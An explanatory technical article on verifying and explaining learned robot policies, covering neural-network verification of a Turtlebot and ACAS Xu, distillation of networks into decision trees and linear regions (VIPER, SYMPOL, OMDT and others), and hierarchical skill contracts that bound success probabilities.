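# Verifying and explaining learned robot controllers through simpler hierarchical models

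## What is a learned robot policy, and why is it hard to verify or explain?

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Engineers long wrote such rules by hand. A learned policy instead uses a neural network, a chain of weighted sums and simple switches, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the robot does its task well. Even when the robot performs very well, nobody can tell from several hundred weights, let alone several million, that it will never hit a wall or why it just turned left. Researchers have therefore tried to turn the network, or the safety rules around it, into a simpler model and use that model for proofs and explanations. It may be a decision tree (nested yes-or-no tests on the robot's state, with an action at each end point) or a hierarchy of small controllers.

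### A robot with three actions

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) examines a neural network that steers the Turtlebot 3, an inexpensive wheeled research robot, to a target without a map. Each of the robot's seven laser range sensors, set 30 degrees apart, measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in its direction, up to one metre. The network takes these seven distances plus the angle and distance to the target, passes the nine numbers through two layers of 16 units each, and returns one output for each of three actions: move forward, turn left and turn right.

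The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including where the obstacles are. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes after an action. Here, a turn changes the robot's heading but not its position. The policy and the dynamics form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next observation.

The problem a robot policy learns to solve is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, discounts later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only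 on the current state and action. The Turtlebot fits this model imperfectly because its nine readings capture only part of the state. Two different rooms can produce the same readings, and the policy must then output the same action in both.

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for policy weights that make the expected (usually discounted) return large, where the return is the total reward a policy collects in one episode. At each step, the Turtlebot's reward was 3 × (previous distance to target − new distance) − 0.001, with an extra +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. A collision therefore lowers the reward by as much as moving a third of a unit away from the target. This penalty discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out, so a policy with a high return may still crash occasionally.

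### Testing, falsification, verification

Amir and colleagues kept 780 trained policies, each with a success rate of at least 96 per cent during training. Such a rate is measured by running the robot in sample situations and counting the successes. Falsification instead searches deliberately for a behaviour that breaks the requirement. A specific instance of such behaviour is called a counterexample, and it can be a particular set of readings or a start state with the path that follows. A counterexample shows that the policy violates the requirement, but failing to find one does not prove that the policy meets it. Sampling of this kind is common in industry because it scales, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, but it gives no formal guarantee.

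Verification covers every behaviour in a stated class, and given enough time, a complete method produces either a proof or a counterexample. Amir and colleagues checked Turtlebot policies exhaustively and found 2,126 violations of the collision requirements. A gradient attack, which changes the readings step by step to push the policy toward the forbidden output, found only 1,421 of them, missing about a third.

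All this presupposes a specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour. Robotics borrows its language from software verification: linear temporal logic, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe as ordinary logic with added operators for time, among them □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until"). For the Turtlebot one might write

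□ ¬collision ∧ ◇ target

In words, the robot is never in collision, and at some moment it is at the target. Both conditions are needed, since a robot that spins on the spot forever satisfies the first. A single finite run can refute "never collides", but no finite run can refute "eventually arrives", because the robot might still get there. Many proofs for learned controllers therefore fix a verification horizon, the number of steps or length of time that the proof covers, and require arrival within it. If the system has finitely many states, model checking can explore all its possible executions and either confirm the property or return a counterexample trace. Verification becomes harder for a robot moving among continuous distances and angles, because it has infinitely many states.

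### One step or many

Marzari and colleagues divide the field into single-step and multi-step questions. The single-step question is whether the network can pick a forbidden action near a given state. If π is the policy, X a set of readings and Y the set of forbidden outputs, the question is whether π(x) is in Y for some x in X. For the Turtlebot, X might contain all readings with an obstacle close ahead and free space to one side, and Y all outputs that select "forward". Answering this question doesn't require a model of the dynamics. The multi-step question is whether the closed loop can ever reach a collision from any state in a set of initial states. This does require a model of the dynamics, because each action changes the next reading.

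Amir and colleagues asked both kinds of question about their 780 policies. Three single-step checks tested whether the robot could drive into an obstacle dead ahead, slightly left or slightly right while a turn was available. Despite their high success rates, 752 policies failed at least one. This is possible because the checks cover every combination of readings within the bounds, and the combinations that lead to a collision may be rare in training. The other 28 policies passed all three, but 26 of them failed at least one of three further checks, which tested whether the robot could get trapped turning on the spot, either alternating left and right or turning in one direction forever. Turning in place cannot cause a collision, so the fault lies in the sequence of turns rather than in any single one.

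The loop questions required that obstacles not vanish between one step and the next, so the team made the angle between neighbouring sensors equal to the turning angle. After a right turn, the readings l₁…l₇ therefore become l₂…l₈, and only one reading is new. Single-step queries usually finished within seconds, two-step queries within minutes and twelve-step queries within hours. Of all queries, 9.6 per cent hit the twelve-hour limit, and all of these were twelve-step queries.

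The best-documented case of a learned controller passing single-step checks but still failing to avoid near collisions comes from aviation. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several single-step properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One was that the advice "clear of conflict" never appears when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Five years later, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) ran the prototype in closed loop with simple flight dynamics. They made collisions easier to avoid by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that only flies straight. Their search still usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into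 range, but flew too slowly to get clear. In another it was already moving away from the intruder's line, and the network's advisory steered it back. Single-step properties can't capture either failure, because both depend on how far the aircraft moves between decisions.

Random testing would have been a poor substitute for verification. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters. The batches averaged 17.07 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the aircraft were closing vertically, so most batches of the second kind contained none.

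Conversely, a failed single-step check is a warning but doesn't prove that the robot will crash, because the forbidden action may occur only at sensor readings that the closed loop never produces. Marzari and colleagues nevertheless consider single-step tools the most mature part of the field, and they note that multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks.

### Why exact checking is hard

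The units in these networks are mostly rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, x), so a positive input passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Each ReLU is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and checking whether it can produce a forbidden output is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Verification is hard because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. The Turtlebot's 32 ReLUs allow about 4.3 billion patterns, and the 300 in a single ACAS Xu network allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A twelve-step query about the Turtlebot chains twelve copies of its network, for a total of 384 ReLUs.

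Cleverness can avoid most of these cases but, as far as anyone knows, not always. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the single-step problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, later repaired gaps in the proof. The argument has two parts. If someone supplies the right on-off pattern, a linear program confirms it fast, which places the problem in the class NP. For the hardness part, Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT, the standard puzzle of making a list of three-term logical clauses true together, into a network. Small groups of units imitate "or" and "not". The snag is that a network accepts any real number as input while logic wants only 0 and 1, so they attach to each input x a gadget that computes

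z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. Demanding z = 0 forces every input to be true or false. A checker that was fast on all networks would then be fast on all 3-SAT puzzles, and nobody has such an algorithm. The hardness persists for networks with just one layer and one output. It disappears if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, which is one formal reason to want a smaller model.

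NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Reluplex proved properties of 300-unit networks because many ReLUs never needed a case split, and newer verifiers handle larger networks. Long horizons are harder to overcome. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network that feeds its output back in as its next input, as happens when policy and dynamics together form one such network. Even with layers only four units wide, the difficulty of deciding whether this loop can reach a bad region depends on how the query specifies the step limit. If it writes the limit as a tally, with one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete. If it writes the limit in binary, so that a short numeral can stand for an enormous number of steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, which provably puts it beyond any polynomial-time algorithm. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that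 no algorithm answers it correctly for every network. The proof builds networks that simulate arbitrary computer programs in exact arithmetic, and trained robot policies need not resemble them. But it rules out a general method, so the way forward is to restrict the dynamics or the weights.

### Why errors grow over many steps

Practical tools approximate the reachable set, which contains all states that the closed loop can enter from given start states. One step of the closed loop is g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where f is the dynamics and π is the policy. Computing the exact image of a set of states under g is generally intractable when the dynamics are nonlinear and the policy is a neural network. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to compute a simple shape, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain the image,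 and then use that shape as the start set for the next step. This over-approximation contains every state the robot can reach and possibly some it can't. If it contains no unsafe states, the robot is safe over the horizon. If it contains any, the result is inconclusive, because the robot may never reach them.

This slack compounds with each step. Suppose an upright square bounds the possible positions of an obstacle relative to the Turtlebot, and the robot turns by 30 degrees. Seen from the robot, the square is now tilted, and the smallest upright square around it has 1.87 times the area. Each further turn enlarges the square by the same factor. After twelve turns, the robot faces its original direction and the true set is unchanged, but the computed square has about 1,780 times its original area. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect. Using better-fitting shapes and tracking the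 set more carefully reduces it but takes more computing time.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measures the effect on a simulated rover with a small ReLU network, one obstacle and bounded errors in its position estimate. It compares two estimates of the set of states from which a collision might follow. One comes from NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets step by step, and the other from the paper's own method, which solves an equation for the set's boundary on a grid. The step-by-step set had 1.86 times the volume of the other at a horizon of half a second, 3.15 times at two seconds and 3.17 times at 2.5 seconds. This is a single experiment, but the smaller set is itself an over-approximation, so the step-by-step set probably exceeds the true set by larger factors than these.

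### What would count as an explanation

Explanations of a policy also vary in scope. A local explanation gives the reason for one action. It might be a counterfactual, which *TREX* (2026) describes as modelling an alternative scenario to show why the agent took one action rather than another. For example, the robot would have gone straight if the front reading had been ten centimetres longer. A saliency map instead highlights the inputs that seem to have mattered, though *STACHE* (2025) cites evidence that such maps can be unreliable. In discrete environments, *STACHE* uses exact search to find the connected region of states around the current one in which the action stays the same.

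A global explanation summarises the whole policy. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lists more readable approximations of the policy, such as graphs or decision trees, among the common forms. Its own method builds on demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. Local explanations do not add up to a global one. Each turn of a Turtlebot caught in the left-right loop may have a sensible local explanation, but an operator who hears these one at a time will not learn that the robot is making no progress.

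### Replacing the network or describing it

Research on explanation also separates agents that are interpretable by construction from post-hoc methods, which leave the trained network in place and interpret it afterwards. A decision tree can serve in either role. Distillation trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the behaviour of a more complex one. The surrogate's fidelity is how often it chooses the same action as the original policy. If a distilled tree replaces the network on the robot, a proof about the tree is a proof about the robot's controller, subject to the model of the dynamics. If the network stays in control and the tree only describes it, the proof applies to the network only if someone also shows that the two agree closely enough in the situations that matter.

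Bak and Tran's aircraft study is a small example of this choice. Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a coarse grid before the network runs, which turns the policy into something like a large lookup table. With the controlled aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system has no collisions at its once-a-second checks. They state that this does not make the original system safe. The proof covers the controller on board only if the aircraft also uses the rounding step in flight.

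## How is a neural policy turned into a decision tree?

The simplest way is to record the states the network encounters and the action it outputs in each, then fit a tree to these records. A standard algorithm called CART (classification and regression trees) builds the tree from the top down. It tries every test of the form "variable ≤ threshold", keeps the one that best separates the records by action, and repeats this in each of the two resulting groups. It stops when a group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. For the Turtlebot, the first test might be whether the front reading is below 0.3 metres.

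Such a recording contains only states that the network itself reaches. Suppose the tree copies the network slightly wrongly and drifts closer to a wall than the network ever went. It has no examples for that situation, so its next action may be wrong too, and the errors compound. To deal with this, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an imitation algorithm from 2011, runs the current tree, looks up what the network would have done in every state the tree reached, adds those examples to the data and refits the tree.

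### VIPER, step by step

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adapts DAgger to decision trees. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states. The network drives in the first round, and the latest tree drives in every later one.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there.
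3. Add these pairs to everything collected in earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a wrong action could cost a lot.
5. Fit a new tree to that training set with CART.

After the last round, VIPER tests all the trees and keeps the best, which may not be the newest. For the video game Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

Step 4 is what separates VIPER from DAgger. The probability of drawing a state s is proportional to the weight

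w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return the network would collect from s onward. Q(s, a) is the return if the robot first takes action a and the network then resumes control. The minimum is the return after the most damaging action, so w(s) is the largest loss of return that one wrong action in s can cause.

Suppose the Turtlebot is half a unit from its target, with the rewards given earlier and no discounting. If it faces the target across open floor, its worst action is a needless turn that it then has to reverse, which wastes two steps and lowers its total reward by 0.002. If an obstacle is directly ahead, V is still about 2.5 (1.5 for the remaining distance and 1 for arriving), but driving forward earns about −1 in total if a collision ends the episode. The weight is then about 3.5, so VIPER draws the second state about 1,750 times as often as the first. CART therefore uses its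 early tests to separate states near obstacles.

Some training methods produce a network that outputs action probabilities but no Q-values. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value. The weight is then the gap between the log probabilities of the most and least likely actions. This weighting is reasonable only if the gap is largest in the states where mistakes matter most.

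The weight also does not depend on which wrong action the tree takes. With an obstacle ahead and free space on both sides, turning left may be as good as turning right. But if the network turned right, a tree that turns left is penalized as heavily as one that drives forward into the obstacle. The tree may then use several tests to reproduce an arbitrary choice.

### The performance bound

The theory starts from an exact identity. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let ℓ be the average of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states the student visits, where a is the action the student takes there. Then

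return of network − return of student = T × ℓ

The whole loss is therefore the sum of what the student's individual choices cost. An algorithm can't easily minimise ℓ directly, so Bastani and colleagues minimise a simpler quantity that is never smaller, the weight w(s) multiplied by a penalty for disagreeing with the network. If ε is the lowest average value of this quantity that any policy in the student's class achieves on the collected states, then with high probability at least one student from the training rounds satisfies

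return of student ≥ return of network − Tε − (a term that barely grows with T)

The number of rounds required grows at least with the square of the episode length. DAgger's corresponding bound has uTε in place of Tε. Its ε counts disagreements without weighting them, and u is the largest loss that a wrong action can cause in any state.

The difference matters in tasks that a single mistake can end. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Suppose it earns one point per step for 200 steps, but nothing once the pole has fallen. An early fall loses nearly 200 points, so u is about 200. If a student disagrees with the network on 1 per cent of steps, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, which is useless because the maximum score is 200. If those disagreements occur only where the worst action loses one point, the weighted bound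 allows a loss of 200 × 0.01 = 2 points. If they occur where the pole is about to fall, the weighted bound rightly allows a loss of 400 points too.

The theorem applies to Q-DAgger, a general version of the algorithm, and doesn't strictly cover VIPER. It assumes a convex loss, one whose graph has a single valley that an optimiser can descend reliably. Fitting a decision tree doesn't involve such a loss, so VIPER uses CART instead and keeps the weighting as a heuristic.

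### A student that disagrees almost everywhere

Bastani and colleagues also constructed an example to show how badly counting disagreements can mislead. With T = 30 and the paper's constant α set to 0.5, the positions form a line from −9 to 9, and the run starts at 0. The right end gives a reward of T − α = 29.5. The left end gives no reward, but moving down from position −8, one step before it, leads to a reward of 30. The network goes left eight times and then down. The student can only be one of two very simple policies.

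| Student | Steps on which it disagrees with the network | Return | Average cost per step (ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | about 3% (1/T) | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | about 97% (1 − 1/T) | 29.5 | 0.017 (α/T) |

The "always left" policy matches the network perfectly until position −8, the one place where the choice matters, and then walks past the prize. The "always right" policy matches the network almost nowhere but loses only half a point. The percentages come from the paper's proof. Both runs actually end after ten steps, which makes the shares 10 and 90 per cent and supports the same conclusion.

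But the example supports ℓ better than it supports the weight VIPER actually uses. Under the paper's definitions, attempting a move that a position doesn't offer ends the run with no reward. The worst action therefore loses the full 30 at every position between the two ends, so all of those positions get the same weight, and a resampled training set would still favour "always left".

VIPER's weighting helped in one experiment but made little difference in another. On Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that DAgger needed trees about ten times as large as VIPER's to get a perfect score. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with unweighted distillation on trees limited to a depth of five or eight tests, and the two performed about equally well. The weighting seems to help most when the tree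 is allowed to grow large, but a person is unlikely to read a large tree.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) introduces EXPLAIN, one of two later methods that change what the weighting takes into account. Its training objective has two terms. The first is the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) of the action the student takes, so deviations that lose more reward count for more than harmless ones. The second penalises every difference between the student's action probabilities and the network's, which keeps the student close to the network even where the choice of action matters little. EXPLAIN works from a fixed set of recorded episodes, whereas DAgger and VIPER must keep querying the network about new states. However, it trains by gradient, so its students are linear policies rather than trees. Its bound on the student's return multiplies the squared largest difference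 between the two policies' action probabilities by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 495,000, while the return cannot exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1. The bound is therefore useful as a training objective, but it guarantees nothing unless the two policies are almost identical.

The other method is for robots that work in teams. If each robot's tree imitates its own network separately, small errors can break the robots' coordination. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows all the trees together, one level at a time. When choosing a test for one robot's tree, it predicts what the others' finished trees will do and discards examples in which too few of the robots would act correctly.

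### Training the tree directly

Distillation optimises a neural network but then runs a tree trained to imitate it, and the tree can perform much worse. On a simulated pendulum, Marton and colleagues found that the network scored −169 and the depth-five tree distilled from it scored −1,251, where higher is better. Their alternative, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher network.

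Decision trees are hard to train with gradient methods, which need small changes in a parameter to produce small changes in behaviour. Shifting a tree's threshold slightly usually changes no action, and occasionally changes one abruptly. Earlier researchers used soft decision trees, in which every test combines all the variables and sends the state down both branches with different probabilities. These train well but are hard to read. In one cart-pole example, the first test of an ordinary tree was "pole velocity ≤ −0.800", while that of the soft tree was σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99), where σ squashes its input to a value between 0 and 1. Converting the soft tree into an ordinary one after training brings the mismatch back.

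SYMPOL keeps an ordinary tree throughout training. Each node holds a score and a threshold for every variable, and compares only the highest-scoring variable with its threshold. When the tree chooses an action, the algorithm rounds the result of each test to yes or no. When it computes gradients, it skips the rounding and treats the test as smooth, which is called a straight-through estimator. The gradients are therefore approximate, but the policy that collects reward in training is the same one that later runs. On the pendulum, SYMPOL scored −305 in training and −323 afterwards.

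Training a tree this way is less stable than training a network, because changing a test near the top changes which states reach the nodes below it. To compensate, Marton and colleagues collect more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount. They also use a full neural network to estimate values during training, but the robot doesn't need that network afterward. SYMPOL is still limited by what a small tree can represent. On a simulated lunar landing task, it did better than the distilled trees but scored −57, compared with the network's 241.

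### Finding the best small tree

If the tree has to be small, imitating the best unrestricted policy is the wrong goal, even if the distillation is perfect. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show this on a slippery 12 × 12 grid with holes. The best unrestricted policy often passes through the right-hand part of the grid. VIPER's depth-three tree used some of its eight leaves to copy the actions there, although it never reached that area itself, so it had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left. DAgger's theory guarantees good results in the limit only if the student can represent everything the teacher does, which a tree with eight leaves can't.

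Vos and Verwer's tool, OMDT, therefore drops the teacher and searches for the tree with the highest return. It needs the complete Markov decision process, with finitely many states and every transition probability. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may take any value and others must be 0 or 1. The continuous variables x(s, a) record how often, with discounting, the policy takes action a in state s, and the program maximises

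Σ x(s, a) × (expected reward for a in s)

One set of constraints makes the visits to each state consistent with the transition probabilities. The 0-or-1 variables select a test for each node and an action for each leaf. A final constraint, x(s, a) ≤ π(s, a)/(1 − γ), links the visits to the tree's choices, where π(s, a) is 1 if the tree chooses action a in state s and 0 otherwise. It forces x(s, a) to 0 for actions the tree doesn't take, so those actions add no reward.

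On the slippery grid, OMDT's tree scored 0.68 after two hours and VIPER's scored 0.19, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1. OMDT's search also avoids a weakness of CART, which picks tests one at a time. If the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, testing either condition alone doesn't separate the actions, so CART has no basis for choosing the first test. But OMDT's search is slow enough that it proved its tree optimal within two hours in only 7 of 13 test problems, and in tic-tac-toe, the largest, it still scored below VIPER at the time limit.

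*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small tree that no method could find by copying the fastest policy exactly. In the example, a robot must leave a maze and slips on 10 per cent of its moves. The fastest policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and a tree needs depth four to represent it. The best depth-two tree takes 13.3 steps. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner and assigns poor actions there, which matter only on the rare occasions when the robot slips into the corner.

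Their tool, dtPAYNT, searches sets of candidate trees instead of putting everything into one program. For each set, it computes the best policy in a larger class that includes policies no small tree can represent. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the set. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent the policy. If one can, it becomes the new best tree. If none can, the tool splits the set and examines the parts. dtPAYNT can handle hundreds of thousands of states if a good small tree exists. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates the current tree, computes the best tree for those values, and repeats. This runs faster than OMDT, but the optimality proof covers each update rather than the whole search.

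A third approach starts with an optimal policy and removes decisions that barely affect its value. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a tolerance ε for the lost value. In the paper's example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site and slides south on a tenth of its moves. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Removing decisions for states that the optimal policy never reaches leaves 21 nodes without losing any value. With ε = 0.001, only five nodes remain, and they encode the rule "go up to the edge, then right to the edge, then down". A model checker computes the value of each tree before the tool returns it, which guarantees that the loss stays within ε.

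All of these tools need a finite model, which a robot with continuous sensors doesn't provide. Rounding each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs to ten levels would give a billion combinations. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) needs neither a model nor a teacher, because it searches systematically through trees and tries them out on the system itself. It guarantees the fewest steps to the goal only for a given set of start states, a fixed grid of thresholds and a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

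### Why continuous actions and single-variable tests make trees grow

Many robot controllers output a continuous quantity such as a motor force, but each leaf in an ordinary decision tree holds one fixed value. If a steering command should equal a heading error between −1 and 1, a tree that must stay within 0.05 of the correct command needs 20 leaves, each covering a range of 0.1. If the command is the average of two such inputs, the tree needs 400 leaves, and with three inputs it needs 8,000. A single leaf that holds a linear formula could represent any of these commands exactly.

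VIPER is also harder to use with continuous actions, because its weight requires finding a minimum over all actions. This is easy with three actions but requires a search when there are infinitely many possible forces. Marton and colleagues treat VIPER as inapplicable to continuous-action tasks, and *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as scaling poorly to them. Bastani and colleagues did extract a tree with numerical outputs for a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, but it had 9,757 nodes.

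A tree that tests one variable at a time can grow large even when there are only two actions. Suppose a robot should brake whenever it is less than two seconds from an obstacle. On a chart of distance against speed, the boundary between braking and driving is a slanted line. A test such as "distance ≤ 1 metre" can only cut horizontally or vertically, so the tree approximates the line with a staircase, and each step requires more tests. With ten speed bands, each with its own distance threshold, the tree needs about 20 leaves. Marton and colleagues therefore expect such trees to suit tasks with distinct categories better than tasks governed by physical relationships. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits CART once to 100,000 examples with 50 variables each and gets about 1,800 tests per robot at depth 15 and 4,200 at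 depth 20.

One remedy is to prune the tree after it is built. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of a distilled tree step by step and measures performance after each cut. Another remedy is to allow oblique tests, which combine variables, as in "distance − 2 × speed ≤ 0". These tests make the tree shallower but are harder to read, particularly when they combine ten variables instead of two.

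### Regions with a linear controller in each

Voronoi distillation does not use a tree, and it addresses both causes of growth. It places reference points, called codewords, in the state space and assigns every state to the nearest one. Each codeword has a linear controller, which outputs a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. With straight-line distance, the border between two neighbouring regions is flat and can slant in any direction, so the method does not need a staircase to approximate a slanted border.

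In its first version, *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) starts with a single region. The algorithm runs the network, gives each region the examples that fall into it, and fits that region's controller to them. Periodically, it goes back through the latest episode and places a new codeword where a controller's average error becomes too large and the state is far enough from the existing codeword. It also merges neighbouring regions whose controllers have nearly the same weights. Like a plain count of disagreements, the error criterion ignores consequences, because an error of a given size counts the same in open space as at the edge of a pit. On a navigation task with a pit in the middle, the distilled policies sometimes led the agent into it.

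*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the critic, the network that estimates Q during training, to place new codewords. For states far enough from their codeword, the critic estimates the value of the action that the linear controller would take. The algorithm keeps the share of states with the lowest values, groups them into clusters, and puts new codewords at the cluster centres. On a simulated lunar landing, this method used about 56 regions to get returns similar to those of random placement with 152. VIPER is similar, but it measures how much a state's possible loss is relative to what the network itself would earn, while this method ranks states by Q alone. The difference may matter because a state from which even the network does badly also has a low Q, so the method can add regions there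 that bring no improvement.

A three-region policy for the mountain-car task shows what the result looks like. An underpowered car in a valley has to rock backwards to gain enough speed for the hill on its right. With x for position and v for velocity, the force in the middle region is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

When the car is at rest at x = −0.5, this formula gives a force of −0.64, which pushes the car left. Once the car rolls right faster than about 0.016, the force becomes positive and speeds it up. High on the left slope, another formula gives a force that pushes the car back down, and on the right-hand hill the force is 1.

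Each formula is easy to read, but the regions are harder. A leaf's region is defined by a short list of conditions, whereas a Voronoi region depends on the positions of all the neighbouring codewords. Deproost and colleagues name describing these borders as an open problem. Distance is also a questionable measure when the variables have different units. In mountain car, position spans 1.8 units and velocity only 0.14, so distance depends almost entirely on position, which is probably why the three regions form nearly parallel bands. With many variables, the nearest codeword may be hardly nearer than the others, in which case the regions no longer group states that are usefully alike.

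## How can a policy be divided into levels?

The trees and linear regions of the previous section choose a new action at every step. A policy can also be divided over time. An upper level chooses a skill, such as "leave this room by the east door", and a lower-level controller picks the actions until an exit condition holds. Then the upper level chooses again. If the Turtlebot needs 60 actions to cross a room, the upper level makes one decision for all 60.

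Researchers use several names for the lower-level pieces. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill with a defined start and end. Control engineers call them modes, each with a simple control law that applies until a switching condition holds.

*Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*, by Pathak, Pulina and colleagues, makes an early argument for verifying robots this way. They wrote the low-level motions of the humanoid robot iCub by hand and applied reinforcement learning only on top of them. The learned upper level then forms a Markov chain with finitely many states, so a probabilistic model checker can compute the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Dividing a robot's raw state space into a very fine grid instead produces far too many cells, as with the Turtlebot's nine inputs.

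### Crossing three rooms

Suppose a robot has to cross three rooms in a row, and each room has its own controller. The chance that the whole crossing succeeds is

P(room 1) × P(room 2, given where room 1 ended) × P(room 3, given where room 2 ended)

If each controller succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state in which the previous one can end, all three succeed with probability at least 0.99³, or about 0.970. This holds even if the outcomes in the rooms aren't independent. A clumsy crossing of the first room may well make the second one harder, but the 0.99 bound already covers the hardest state in which the first crossing can end.

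The condition must hold for every state, not just on average. Suppose the robot can enter the second room in 100 states, and the controller there always succeeds from 99 of them and never from the other one. Its average success rate across those states is 0.99, but if the first controller always ends in the state where the second fails, the robot never gets across.

A more ordinary failure is a mismatch between exit and entry conditions. Suppose the second controller was trained from starts near the middle of the doorway at low speed, while the first counts any pass through the doorway as a success, whatever the robot's position or speed. If a fifth of those successful passes end too fast or too far to one side, the second controller's behavior from there is unknown. The guaranteed probability of success for the whole crossing falls to 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.78. Even if the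 second controller succeeds from half of these unfamiliar starts, the total is only about 0.87. Testing the three controllers separately, each from its own training starts, would miss this drop because each would still score 0.99.

### Contracts between levels

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, turn these conditions into what amounts to a contract for each skill. It specifies a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit, and a minimum probability p of reaching an exit state within that limit from any entry state. For any two skills, the exit set of one must also lie entirely inside the entry set of the other or not overlap it at all, so the same next skills are available whichever exit state a skill reaches.

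This allows a very small model of the upper level, in which all states that permit the same skills become one abstract state. Choosing a skill leads to the next abstract state with probability p and to a failure state with probability 1 − p. Neary and colleagues' main theorem is that if every skill satisfies its contract, the real chance of reaching the target is at least the chance computed in this model. They prove it by matching each successful route through the model with a set of real runs that is at least as probable. The sets for different routes don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added.

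The calculation can also be done in reverse, with an optimiser finding how reliable each skill must be for the whole task to reach a required success rate. Neary and colleagues tried this in a simulated labyrinth with 12 skills, lava in some of the rooms, and a 10 per cent chance that each action would go wrong. The task was to reach the exit with probability at least 0.95. The shortest route used four skills, and the one that crosses the upper lava room had to succeed with probability about 0.97. After 500,000 training steps, that skill had reached only 0.88. The optimiser then switched to a longer route around the lava, which used five other skills with success probabilities of about 0.99 each, giving 0.99⁵, or 0.951, for the whole route. Skills that neither route needed received no training.

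The whole system met its target in under two million training steps, while a single network for the entire labyrinth took about 30 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the single network doesn't get the entry and exit conditions that a designer supplied for the skills.

In another version, the system pushes a ball through the labyrinth. To be in an entry or exit set, the ball must be within half a metre of a given point and moving no faster than half a metre per second. Limiting speed as well as position rules out the kind of mismatch in the three-room example.

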